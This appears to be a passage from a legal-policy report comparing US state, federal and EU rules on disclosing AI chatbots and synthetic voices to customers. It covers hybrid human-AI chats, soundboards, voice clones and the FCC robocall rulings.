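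Since then, several legislatures and the European Commission have dealt with the answer separately from the label, in three main ways:

- **A duty to disclose when asked.** Utah requires this of businesses dealing with consumers. The Commission expects it of every system under paragraph 1.
- **A ban on claiming to be human.** AB 1609 imposes one on large businesses' customer service chatbots.
- **A duty to take precautions against such claims.** Washington imposes this on operators of companion chatbots, and Adam's Law will do so for children, along with claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

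These rules produce different results when a customer types "Are you a real person?" and Anna replies "I'm here to help with your sofa!" The reply doesn't break AB 1609's ban because Anna has not claimed to be human, but the chain may still have to give notice because its customers are likely to be misled. The reply does break Utah's rule, because the customer asked clearly and was not told that Anna is a machine. It also falls short of what the Commission expects.

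Washington's law and AB 1609 also treat unpredictable models differently. Under Washington's law, as Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it, an operator must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when asked, or from otherwise contradicting its notice. An operator that trains, tests and filters its chatbot properly has complied even if the chatbot once denies being a machine. AB 1609's good-faith standard applies to how quickly a business connects customers to staff, not to the ban on representing a chatbot as human. A business whose model denies being a machine once in 100,000 chats would have to argue either that the model's statement was not the business's own representation, or that the failure was beyond its reasonable control, which is an excuse under the act.

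According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington's is the only one of the twelve state companion laws that protects users of any age from such claims. Several others protect only minors. Washington's rule covers only companion chatbots and people who use them personally, so it doesn't apply to a clinic's phone bot.

Role play is a difficult case. An adult in Seattle might ask a companion to play a ship's captain, and another character in the story might demand to know whether the captain is a man or a machine. Under Utah's rule, that would not count as a clear and unambiguous request to find out what the software is. Washington's rule doesn't require the request to be clear and unambiguous, so a careful operator would have the captain avoid the question or step out of the story. Adults who chose the fiction may find this irritating, but an exception for role play would be hard to operate because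 Meta's characters were also playing roles.

### What notice does to customers

The best-known experiment on notice, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either human staff or a voice bot. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers ended those calls sooner and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot was the same.

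If an undisclosed bot sold to 20 of every 100 people it called, the same bot would sell to about four after an opening notice. Sales fell less when the bot disclosed itself later, and among customers who had used AI before. Sellers would therefore prefer to have the bot make its pitch before disclosing itself, which Article 50 forbids and California's bot law does not clearly rule out. Because far more people have used AI now than in 2019, the effect on a sales call today is probably smaller, though an experiment on one company's customers isn't enough to establish by how much.

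More recent work separates trust in the speaker from the effect of the message. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who disclosed nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI. The experiments didn't test chatbots that talk to customers, but they suggest that a shop that keeps quiet about its bot may lose more trust if customers find out than if it had told them.

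Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying an AI had written it, some saw a label saying a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

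This result casts doubt on the Commission's reasoning that people who know they are dealing with AI will adjust how far they trust it, since the participants knew and, on average, did not adjust. Their response is defensible, because a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it. But a customer who is told that an armchair is oak can't check the claim and has to decide whether to trust the speaker, so her position is closer to that of Luo's customers. Neither result can be assumed to hold in a chat window, where a customer has come with a question and wants an answer more than a conversation.

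Habituation could weaken all of these effects. Luo's customers heard a disclosure when it was still a novelty. Someone who opens a chat window every week will see the same sentence each time, and once she stops reading it, it will do little to reduce sales or protect her. This is a reason to vary the notice with the risk, as the Commission proposes, rather than repeat a fixed sentence every three hours. Habituation is less of a problem for a rule that applies when a customer asks, because she is already paying attention.

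### Why a business might keep quiet

The 2019 figures suggest that companies have a strong incentive to withhold notice. Suppose that, without a notice, a furniture chain's bot would persuade 200 of 1,000 customers to buy a $400 armchair. If notice cut purchases by 79.7 per cent, about 41 would buy, and the chain would lose roughly $64,000 in sales. That is close to a worst case, since shoppers who open a chat window have already shown interest and may not care whether a person or a bot answers.

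AB 1609 sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but it does not define a single violation. The chain comes out well ahead by staying silent if the missing notice counts as one violation, but not if each of the 1,000 conversations counts, because the maximum penalty is then $9,995,000. Giving notice also has a cost besides lost trust, because customers who know that Anna is a machine are more likely to use their right under the act to ask for a human agent. The business must try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes or by an appointment within one business day.

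When a disclosure rule binds every competitor, shops are less tempted to pass off a bot as a person, because those that disclose don't lose customers to those that pretend. AB 1609 doesn't cover businesses below its revenue threshold, so a chain with revenue just above $500 million may have to disclose while a smaller rival using the same software does not. The rival still can't deceive customers in the ways California's bot law prohibits.

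Under Article 50, the supplier faces the fine if the notice is missing, while the shop using the bot loses the sales if the notice is given. The supplier therefore has good reason to build a notice in and to refuse requests to remove it. But it also wants to keep its customers, who may prefer the least noticeable notice that the Commission would accept.

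## Conversations shared between a person and a machine

Giving notice is simple when software sends every message. But many chats are hybrid conversations, in which a human and a machine both produce, choose or approve what one side says, so someone must first decide whether the customer is dealing with a machine. At a furniture shop, for example, an employee named Maria might type every reply and let software fix her spelling. She might click "send" on replies that software has written, or she might only watch while Anna, the shop's chatbot, talks to customers. The less Maria does, the stronger the case for a notice, but the laws put the cut-off in different places.

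### When an employee does most of the work

Suppose Maria types her own replies and software corrects the grammar. Paragraph 1 of Article 50 covers only "direct" interaction between an AI system and a person, which typically means that the system itself exchanges messages with the person in real time or close to it. The European Commission treats customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate as outside the rule. The customer is dealing with Maria, even though an AI system edited the text. Maria's shop owes the customer no notice in Maine either, because the customer correctly thinks she is engaging with a human being.

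Software can do a lot more than fix spelling without changing this result. If Maria writes in Polish and a program translates her reply, the customer reads words no human wrote, but Maria decided what they say. The result is less clear when Maria types "3 more weeks, sorry" and the software expands it to 80 words, including an invented explanation that a storm has closed the port. Maria chose the date, but if she sends the message without reading it, no human decided to give the customer that explanation.

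The Commission's rule is stricter when software writes the replies. A service that mixes AI-generated and human-written replies needs a notice for the AI-generated ones, unless these "have been properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". Editing is good evidence of review. An employee who changes a delivery date from Tuesday to Thursday has almost certainly read the sentence containing it, but may not have read the paragraph about the warranty below.

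The guidelines don't separate the two situations cleanly. They also treat an interaction as indirect when another person, rather than the AI system, passes on the AI's output, and that example doesn't require the person to review the output. Suppose Maria asks a general-purpose chatbot the customer's question in another browser tab and pastes the answer into the chat unread. On the wording of the example, the customer is owed no notice. If Maria clicks "send" on an unread draft in the shop's own support software, the customer is owed one, although the text could be the same both times.

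One justification is that the support software's supplier built a product for answering customers, while the general chatbot's provider did not. The Commission also warns against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty, and a regulator could apply that warning to pasting. But the supplier must give the notice, and it can't see whether Maria reads what she sends. It can easily label every message sent without a click, but a click doesn't show that she read the message. A cautious supplier would therefore either label the drafts or record how long staff spend on them.

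### Twelve chats at once

Suppose Maria approves drafted replies in 12 chats at once, and each customer writes about once a minute. She gets a new draft about every five seconds. A typical draft is 60 words long and the customer's message is 20, so at four words a second she needs 20 seconds to read both. She may need another 20 to open the order and check the delivery date. A proper check would then take 40 seconds, eight times as long as she has. In five seconds she can read only the customer's message or the first third of the draft.

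The shop could answer that most drafts need much less time to review. If seven of every ten are greetings and thanks that take five seconds, and the other three take 40, the average is 15.5 seconds, and Maria would still have only a third of the time she needs. But if each customer wrote only once every eight minutes, she would have 40 seconds for every draft, so the number of open chats alone doesn't show whether she is reviewing properly.

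The Commission doesn't define proper review for conversations. The nearest guidance concerns the human review that can exempt published AI-generated text from labelling under paragraph 4. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Correcting the spelling or giving cursory approval isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the human has signed off.

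By that standard Maria isn't reviewing anything, and a program that polished her messages after she clicked would undo even a careful review. The standard may be too demanding for a chat about a sofa. Published text can mislead thousands of readers, and the exception for it also requires a named and reachable person or body to take responsibility for publication. But a customer who is told her sofa will come on Thursday may take the day off work, and if the date is wrong, no editor will print a correction. Regulators will probably accept lighter checks in a chat, but it's hard to see how they could accept a five-second review of a message that takes 15 seconds to read.

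It is also unclear whether the words "as the main interlocutors" add a separate condition. Suppose Maria has only one chat and reads every draft carefully before sending it, but never writes or changes a word, so the software decides what every reply says. If they do, customers of a shop where staff only approve drafts would need a notice, even when the approval is thorough. If the phrase only describes people who properly review and send messages, those customers would not need one.

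A business has good reason to speed Maria up. If she types 40 words a minute, writing a 60-word reply herself takes 90 seconds, and reading the question and checking the order takes another 25, for a total of 115 seconds. Reviewing a draft properly takes 40 seconds in total, so the software nearly triples her output even when she is careful. If she approves a draft every five seconds, she is 23 times as fast as when she writes the replies herself. To test whether she is still reading the drafts, the business could put a wrong delivery date in some practice drafts and count how many she stops.

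### Two Californian answers

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. None of these requirements apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication.

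If a patient writes to a clinic about a rash and a nurse reads the AI's draft before sending it, the clinic doesn't have to tell the patient that AI was involved. If a receptionist reads the draft just as carefully, the clinic must still include a disclaimer, because the receptionist has no licence. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

The exemption makes sense if the disclaimer is meant to tell patients how far to trust the advice, because a nurse who has checked the advice can vouch for it. It doesn't help patients who want to know who wrote a message of sympathy, because a nurse who reviews a message hasn't written it. The statute also doesn't specify how long a review must take or when it must happen. Read literally, it would let a doctor review messages a week after patients received them. A court would almost certainly require the review to come first, since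 a later one wouldn't protect patients.

Legislators added the exemption while the bill was pending. A Medical Board of California (2024) paper listing that summer's amendments described it as covering written communications, but the enacted text covers any "communication". A clinic could use the exemption for a recorded message whose script a nurse had approved, but probably not for a live conversation with a voice bot, because nobody can read the bot's answers before the patient hears them.

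AB 410, the failed 2025 bill on bots, would have brought human oversight into the general law by placing duties on anyone using a bot to "autonomously communicate" with another person. The bill didn't define "autonomously", but according to the California Legislature's committee analysis, the word would exempt bots "with some form of human oversight", in line with AB 3030. The committee described AB 3030 as exempting messages that a provider has "read or reviewed", but the statute requires both.

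The analysis's phrase "some form of human oversight" is a small slip, but it is far looser than either statute. Suppose Anna talks to 500 customers an hour while a supervisor glances at a dashboard. The shop could argue that Anna had a form of oversight and so was not communicating autonomously. The word "autonomously" itself supports the opposite reading, because Anna composes and sends every message without anyone's approval. But California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear, so the shop would have had an argument worth making if the bill had passed.

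### A human who could step in

In Europe, the supervisor with the dashboard makes no difference to whether a company must disclose the bot, because the Commission guidelines don't let companies rely on the mere possibility that a human might intervene. That rule covers most of what companies mean when they advertise a human "in the loop". Maine's test leads to the same result for a different reason, since a customer who takes Anna for a human is mistaken whether or not a supervisor is watching.

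Some systems fall between watching and approving. Suppose the software shows Maria each draft for ten seconds and then sends it unless she stops it. She has the same chance to read it as if she had to click "send", but the replies go out even if she is busy or at lunch. If she had to click, a backlog would keep customers waiting and the shop would notice, but the countdown hides the backlog. Under the Commission's wording, the software sent these messages, not Maria, so they need a notice even if she read every one.

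An AI system that replies after a delay, such as one that answers emails overnight, is also covered. The guidelines say only that direct interaction "typically" happens in real time or close to it, and their examples of suitable notices include a label at the top of an email that an AI agent has written and sent.

### Thirty replies and one handover

Suppose a customer asks about her late sofa and the conversation runs to 30 replies. The software writes replies 1 to 25 under the name Anna. In reply 22 it recommends a $400 beech armchair, truthfully, and the customer orders one. She then has trouble with the delivery address, so Maria takes over and types replies 26 to 30, still as Anna. The customer never sees a notice.

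The software has written 83 per cent of this chat, but California's bot law defines a bot by the activity of the whole account. Suppose every chat has 30 replies. If Maria takes over at reply 26 in one chat out of ten and software alone handles the other nine, staff write five of every 300 replies. The account is then 98 per cent automatic and is surely a bot. If she takes over every chat at reply 26, the account is 83 per cent automatic, and it is unclear whether that is "substantially all" of its activity. The customer's own chat is identical in both cases. Even if Anna is a bot, the shop hasn't broken this law, because it told the truth about the armchair.

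In Maine the shop has probably broken the law by then. For 25 replies a reasonable consumer could easily have taken Anna for a human, which is all the Maine Legislature's test requires. Maria's arrival makes that belief true for the last five replies but doesn't undo the first 25, during which the customer spent $400. The statute sets no minimum share of automated replies, so the shop could break it with a single one.

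The European test applies to each output separately. Replies 1 to 25 come from an AI system interacting directly with the customer, so the system should have included a notice by the first reply. Replies 26 to 30 need no notice if Maria writes them or properly reviews any drafts she uses.

| Law | What a court or regulator examines | Replies 1 to 25, from software | Replies 26 to 30, from Maria |
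|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | The account's overall activity, and the shop's intent | No breach, since the sales claim was true | No breach |
| Maine | What a reasonable consumer may believe | Notice required | No notice, since she is dealing with a human |
| Article 50, paragraph 1 | Each AI output | Notice required by the first reply, from the supplier | No notice |

If the software claimed in reply 22 to have the armchair at home, in order to sell it, the shop might also have broken California's law, but only if the rest of the account's traffic made Anna a bot under that law. If staff typed most of the month's other chats, the statute would not cover the same lie to the same customer. The Maine and European results in the table would not change.

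A notice at the start reading "You are not engaging with a human being" would have satisfied Maine and the Commission, but it would have been wrong from reply 26, when Maria started typing. None of these three rules requires the shop to correct it. A customer who still thinks she is talking to software may not bother to explain that her mother is ill and needs the chair this week, which a person could have acted on. The shop could avoid this with little effort by labelling each message or having Maria introduce herself when she takes over.

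If the customer had instead received no notice and asked "Are you a real person?" at reply 27, Maria could truthfully answer yes. The customer would naturally conclude that she had been talking to a person all along, including when she bought the armchair. The Commission requires AI systems to disclose what they are when somebody asks, but Maria isn't an AI system. Utah's rule has a similar gap, at least on a literal reading, because the customer was dealing with a human by the time she asked. If Maria answered "Yes, I'm Maria, and our AI assistant was helping you until a moment ago," she would probably be doing more than Utah's duty to answer requires.

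A handover from a person to software is worse for the customer than the reverse. If Maria writes replies 1 to 5 and leaves for the night, and software continues as Anna, the customer has very good reason to believe she is talking to a human. Under the Commission's approach, her first interaction with the AI system is at reply 6, so the notice must appear by then. A shop that puts notices only at the start of chats that software opens would not notify her.

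### Recorded speech with a human at the controls

American regulators had a similar argument about telephone calls years before chatbots could write well. A soundboard is a program that lets a telemarketing agent play short recorded clips instead of speaking. The agent listens to the customer and picks a clip, such as an answer about price, but can break in with her own voice. Soundboards are hard to place on a scale from Maria's typing to Anna's autonomy because the agent chooses everything the customer hears but need not say any of it. Someone using voice-changing software, by contrast, still speaks live.

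Since 2009 the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, has barred most sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message unless the person called has agreed in writing. That year Call Assistant, a telemarketing company, asked the FTC's staff whether this applied to soundboard calls. Judge Wilkins (2018), in *Soundboard Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, quotes the company as telling the staff that live agents heard every word the customer said and decided what to answer. The staff replied that the rule didn't prohibit such calls, because a live person controlled the conversation.

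In practice, customers complained that the recordings didn't answer their questions, that no human came on the line when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. Agents were running several calls at once. In a meeting in February 2016, a trade group acknowledged that this was common, and one representative told the staff that no call centre would use soundboards if each agent could handle only one call at a time, because the equipment would not pay for itself.

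In November 2016 the staff withdrew their 2009 letter, effective May 2017, and gave two reasons. First, the rule covers any call that "delivers a prerecorded message", and soundboard calls do. Second, the 2009 letter had treated the soundboard as a substitute for the agent's own voice, but nobody can hold several conversations at once in her own voice.

The industry had a reasonable defence. Soundboards ensure that customers hear required disclaimers accurately, and they give work to people whose accent or disability would otherwise make them hard to understand on the phone. The Soundboard Association, a trade group, argued that the FTC should punish only the companies that abused the technology. However, a regulator can easily establish that a recording played but would find it very difficult to establish how attentive the agent was. Under the staff's reading of the rule's wording, an agent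 who gives one customer her full attention needs the same written consent as one who handles five at once.

The association sued and lost. It argued that the FTC should have consulted the public first and that the rule violated the First Amendment by treating some charity calls differently, but it didn't claim that the staff had misread the rule, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019). The district court rejected both arguments. In April 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the case because a staff letter is not a final agency decision and so a court can't review it. The appeals court therefore never decided whether a human at the controls turns a recording into a conversation. Judge Millett dissented, partly because the FTC's regulations gave companies no way to appeal against staff advice. The Supreme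 Court declined to hear the case in April 2019, as Mauro and Coyle (2019) reported in *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took up the question under a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". NorthStar, an alarm company, argued that soundboard calls were different because a live agent plays many short clips instead of one long message. Yodel Technologies, a telemarketer, asked the FCC to excuse calls it had already made. One of the agency's bureaus refused both requests, so callers need consent even if a live agent controls every clip (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions*, dated 18 December 2020 in the FCC's archive of headlines).

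The FCC later applied the same reasoning to AI. In a February 2024 ruling, quoted by the law firm Troutman (2024), it repeated that a live agent who selects the messages "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition". Another firm, HWG (2024), notes that the ruling also covers AI that listens to the customer and picks which recorded clip to play. Since a live agent's involvement does not exempt the call, replacing the agent with software leaves the caller's duty unchanged.

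The case against Yodel shows that a call run by a human operator can be far from a human conversation. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Yodel's agents played clips such as "Can you hear me okay?" to make people think they were talking to a live human. The FTC counted more than 1.4 billion calls between January 2018 and May 2021, or over a million a day. According to its announcement of the case, more than 500 million went to numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry.

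These telephone rules are stricter than bot disclosure laws because telling people at the start of a call that they will hear recordings doesn't replace their consent. They are also blunter because they depend on what the person hears, regardless of how much thought a human puts into the call. Bot disclosure laws mostly depend on who is answering, so they may not cover a soundboard at all. When a human chooses the clips, there may be no AI system under Article 50 and no generative AI under Utah's rule, and California's bot law doesn't cover ordinary phone lines. Maine's law is the most likely to apply because it covers "any other computer technology". But a shop could argue that a customer is engaging with a human being if an agent listens and chooses every answer. That argument gets weaker with each additional call the agent handles at the same time.

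Maria's 12 chats resemble the soundboard calls, but many support workers type in several chats at once by hand, so having several open doesn't show that software has taken over. According to the trade group, soundboards were profitable only if agents took several calls at a time, whereas draft replies save a shop money even when Maria checks each one. The European Commission can therefore insist on proper review without making the tool pointless, as a one-call limit would apparently have done to soundboards. Like the FTC's staff in 2009, the Commission relies on how people actually use a product, which a shop may change soon after the sale even if the supplier described it accurately at the time.

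### People hidden behind a supposed AI

Sometimes a customer thinks she is dealing with a machine when a human is doing the work. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. But according to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued on 14 January 2025, the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a human for every order.

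The software turned the driver's speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the driver. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, meaning the share of orders completed without help from the restaurant's own staff, even if workers abroad had entered them. In January 2023 one executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began to correct its filings that October, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop such violations but, after considering the company's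 finances, did not fine it.

The order protects investors but doesn't deal with the drivers, who had no way of knowing that a stranger abroad was reading what they said. The bot disclosure laws compared here don't help the drivers either, because each one covers people who don't realise they are dealing with a machine. The drivers' mistake can matter, because a driver who thinks only software is listening may talk freely to her passenger about a medical appointment while she waits at the microphone.

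A European drive-through that worked like Presto's first version would be hard to classify under Article 50. The worker decides what goes into the order, which suggests that a human is dealing with the driver. But the driver only hears the system, and it would be odd to treat a worker she never hears as the main interlocutor. The supplier would probably have to include a notice telling the driver that she is interacting with an AI system. She would then know the voice was artificial and would be even less likely to suspect that a person was reading her words. EU data protection law might separately require the restaurant to tell her who handles her words, but Article 50 would not.

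## Cloned and synthetic voices

A customer who reads Anna's messages can be wrong about whether Anna is a machine. If Anna telephones, the customer can also be wrong about whose voice she is hearing. Suppose Ruth owns the furniture shop and half the town knows her voice. If software called in a voice that belonged to no real person, the customer's only mistake would be to think a person was speaking. If a salesman used software to sound like Ruth, the customer would be right that she was talking to a human but wrong about which one. Software could also call with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. If it used a clone of Ruth's voice, the customer would wrongly think both that a person was speaking and that it was Ruth.

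Being wrong about whose voice is speaking can do more damage than mistaking a machine for a human. In a statement attached to the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described parents who heard what sounded like their child on the phone, claiming to have been kidnapped. It hardly matters to such a parent whether a program or a criminal chose the words. Bot disclosure laws mostly cover whether a machine is speaking, and few telephone rules cover whose voice it is.

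### What listeners can tell

In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played 529 people real and synthetic recordings in English or Mandarin and asked them to pick out the synthetic ones. Listeners spotted 73 per cent of them, with no difference between the languages. Hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners who compared a clone with the real speaker took the two for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. In a separate test, listeners had to say whether a voice was AI-generated, and they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60 per cent of the time.

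If four in ten cloned voices pass as human, a reasonable consumer "may" be misled, which is enough under Maine's chatbot law. It is less clear that the consumer is "likely" to be misled, as California's AB 1609 requires. A provider in Europe could not claim there was "almost no doubt" that the voice was a machine's.

Customers would probably do worse, because these listeners, like the interrogators in the text experiments, were trying to detect a machine, and a phone line carries less of the sound than a good recording does. Ruth's daughter, however, knows her mother's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, and she could ask the caller about last Sunday's lunch.

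Synthetic speech has also lost some of its old giveaways. The California Legislature's committee analysis of AB 410, the failed 2025 bill on bots, describes a demonstration by the start-up Sesame AI in which the voice chuckled, took audible breaths, and stumbled over words and corrected itself, all by design.

### Consent to an artificial voice

The main American rule on synthetic voices comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which is much older than voice-cloning software and also governs soundboard calls. The act bars the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in non-emergency calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed beforehand. A similar rule, with exemptions, covers home lines.

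Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice" in the TCPA. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that both terms cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. It reasoned that a synthetic voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking" the words, so the TCPA treats a clone of Ruth's voice the same as an invented one. Nobody who commented on the question opposed this conclusion.

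The FCC's headline announcing the ruling, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates its effect. AI-voice calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The caller needs consent, which must be in writing if the call advertises something. The message must begin by identifying the business or person responsible for the call, and an advertising call must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

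These rules don't require callers to disclose that a voice is synthetic. Suppose a customer signs a form in January agreeing to automated calls from a furniture shop. In October, a synthetic voice calls her, says "Hello, it's Anna from the furniture shop," and chats with her about armchairs for five minutes. If Anna also tells her how to stop the calls, the shop has followed the federal rules, even though the customer believes Anna is human. But if the shop calls a neighbour who signed nothing, it breaks the law even if Anna opens with "I am an AI system."

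The FCC argued that requiring consent gives people either the right not to receive AI calls or "the knowledge that they should be cautious about them". The first claim is sound. The second holds for unexpected calls, since a person who never agreed to AI calls has reason to be suspicious if she can tell that she is receiving one. But the requirement does little to warn a customer who signed a shop's consent form nine months ago and cannot tell which of the shop's calls it covers.

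The TCPA's rule on artificial voices covers only calls that a business makes. If the customer calls the shop and software answers in Ruth's cloned voice, the federal rule doesn't apply.

### The notice rule the FCC proposed

Six months after the ruling, the FCC proposed requiring a notice. The proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), has the same title as the ruling and appeared in the Federal Register in September 2024. It would have defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses machine learning or other computational technology to process natural language and produce a voice or text for the person called.

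The proposal would have required two disclosures. A business asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls would have had to explain that these might include AI-generated calls. Each call with an AI-generated voice would also have had to begin with a clear statement that it used the technology. The FCC acknowledged that its existing rules did not require such a statement.

Many large businesses had been collecting consent for automated calls for decades, and the FCC asked whether those older agreements should remain valid. If they did, millions of people could keep receiving AI calls because of forms they signed before such calls existed, though they would at least learn from the notice at the start of each call that it used AI. The FCC also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI voices while still accepting a business's other robocalls.

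The comment period closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the rule since. In October 2025 the commissioners instead unanimously proposed simplifying or removing several TCPA rules, including one on abandoned calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. Members of Congress have meanwhile introduced bills that would require disclosure by statute. One, H.R. 1027, would require it when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*. Another, the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, would make call centres disclose AI and transfer the caller to a human in the United States on request. It would also cover calls that customers make to a business.

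In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent, subject to limits on the number of calls and a way to opt out. According to Swenson (2026), *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, the group said that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the current rules dampen free speech. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. In Rouzer (2026), *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, the National Consumer Law Center warned of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices.

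The petition was still pending on 20 October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). If the FCC granted it, voters could receive AI-voice calls they never agreed to, and no federal telephone rule would require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. Some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply.

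### A recording with a human introduction

California has a notice rule for telephone calls, separate from its bot law. Section 2874 of the state's Public Utilities Code applies when a business uses an automatic dialling-announcing device, a machine that places calls and plays recorded messages. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the machine may play its message only after a person has spoken live, in a natural voice, to whoever answers. That person must state the purpose of the call and the business's name, address and telephone number, ask whether the person called agrees to hear the recording, and disclose whether it uses an artificial voice.

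The customer therefore learns about the artificial voice from a human before she hears it, and can refuse. This protects her better than a notice spoken by the machine, but it takes a lot of staff time. If the shop wants a synthetic voice to read an advertisement to 1,000 residents, and each introduction takes 20 seconds, the staff must spend more than five and a half hours on introductions, which removes much of the point of automating the calls.

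The shop could probably avoid the section's duty by using a language model that composes each reply during the call, because the duty applies to prerecorded messages. The federal rule doesn't have this gap, since it covers a voice that is either artificial or prerecorded, while the Californian notice covers a recording that is also artificial. Californian law therefore requires a human introduction for a flat recorded voice that nobody would mistake for a live caller, but probably not for a fluent voice that answers questions.

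### Whether a phone call can be "online"

California's bot law does not fill this gap, because an ordinary phone call does not appear on a public-facing website or app and so is not "online". This holds even when the call travels partly over the internet, because the definition depends on where something appears, and the customer hears the same ring whichever route the signal takes. A deceived customer's lawyer might still raise the point, since many calls now travel this way. Calls from abroad generally enter the United States over internet-protocol networks, according to the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026). But if the route counted, the law could start or stop applying to a call without either party knowing.

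The answer changes if the customer presses a "Talk to Anna" button on the shop's website. The conversation then takes place on a public-facing site, where Anna is an account just as she is in the chat window. A voice call inside a public messaging app is probably online too, and the shop would need an account to make it. So if Anna pretends to be human and lies about the armchairs to sell them, the shop may break the bot law if the customer clicked the button, but not if the customer dialed the shop's number.

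AB 410 would probably have left this as it was, because its definition of a bot still depended on being online. The committee that analysed the bill did worry that lifelike voices in phone calls could trick people into thinking they were speaking to a real person, "or even someone they know", and into giving away passwords.

The committee also accepted that criminals would not obey a disclosure law. It hoped that notices from honest businesses would teach people, especially older people, how common bots are and make them more careful. As with chats, though, people who are used to notices may trust a call that opens without one.

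### Two duties under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to separating the two mistakes. Paragraph 1 of Article 50 covers AI systems that talk with people, including by phone, whatever voice they use. Paragraph 4, the deep fake rule, covers audio that resembles a real person, even if nobody can talk back to it. Suppose Ruth's shop uses software to generate a voicemail greeting in her cloned voice. No AI system is interacting with the caller, so paragraph 1 does not apply, but the greeting may be a deep fake under paragraph 4.

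Under the Act, a deep fake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has produced or altered, that resembles an existing person, thing, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission treats authenticity and truth as alternatives, so falsely appearing to be either is enough. Ruth's greeting is true, since the shop is closed on Monday, but it isn't authentic, because Ruth never said it. California's bot law, by contrast, requires deception about the content as well as a false identity.

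In the Commission's examples, audio that clones the voices of a podcast's regular presenters and has them discuss the news is a deep fake. Using AI to replicate voices for fictional characters in an audiobook is not, as long as nobody is deceived about who the narrators are.

The test for a deep fake protects more people than the obviousness exception in paragraph 1. Whoever uses the audio cannot rely on what an average listener would notice. If children or elderly people are likely to hear it, the audio may qualify as a deep fake because it would fool them. It can also qualify even if the person using it does not intend to deceive anyone.

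The Commission also reads the word "existing" broadly. It says a deep fake may resemble someone who merely "can plausibly exist", because an invented person can deceive people too, and it counts realistic AI personas as persons. Anna's voice, which belongs to nobody, could then be a deep fake. This reading is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to existing persons, and a court might reject it. It also blurs the line between the two duties, since almost any convincing synthetic voice would fall under the deep fake rule.

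The supplier is responsible for the notice under paragraph 1, while the shop must label the deep fake, which on the phone means saying so aloud. One carefully worded sentence could meet both duties. "You are speaking to an AI assistant" might not be enough for Ruth's clone, because a customer could think Ruth had recorded the lines herself, as actors do for telephone menus. "This is an AI system using a computer-generated version of Ruth's voice" makes clear that the voice is also artificial.

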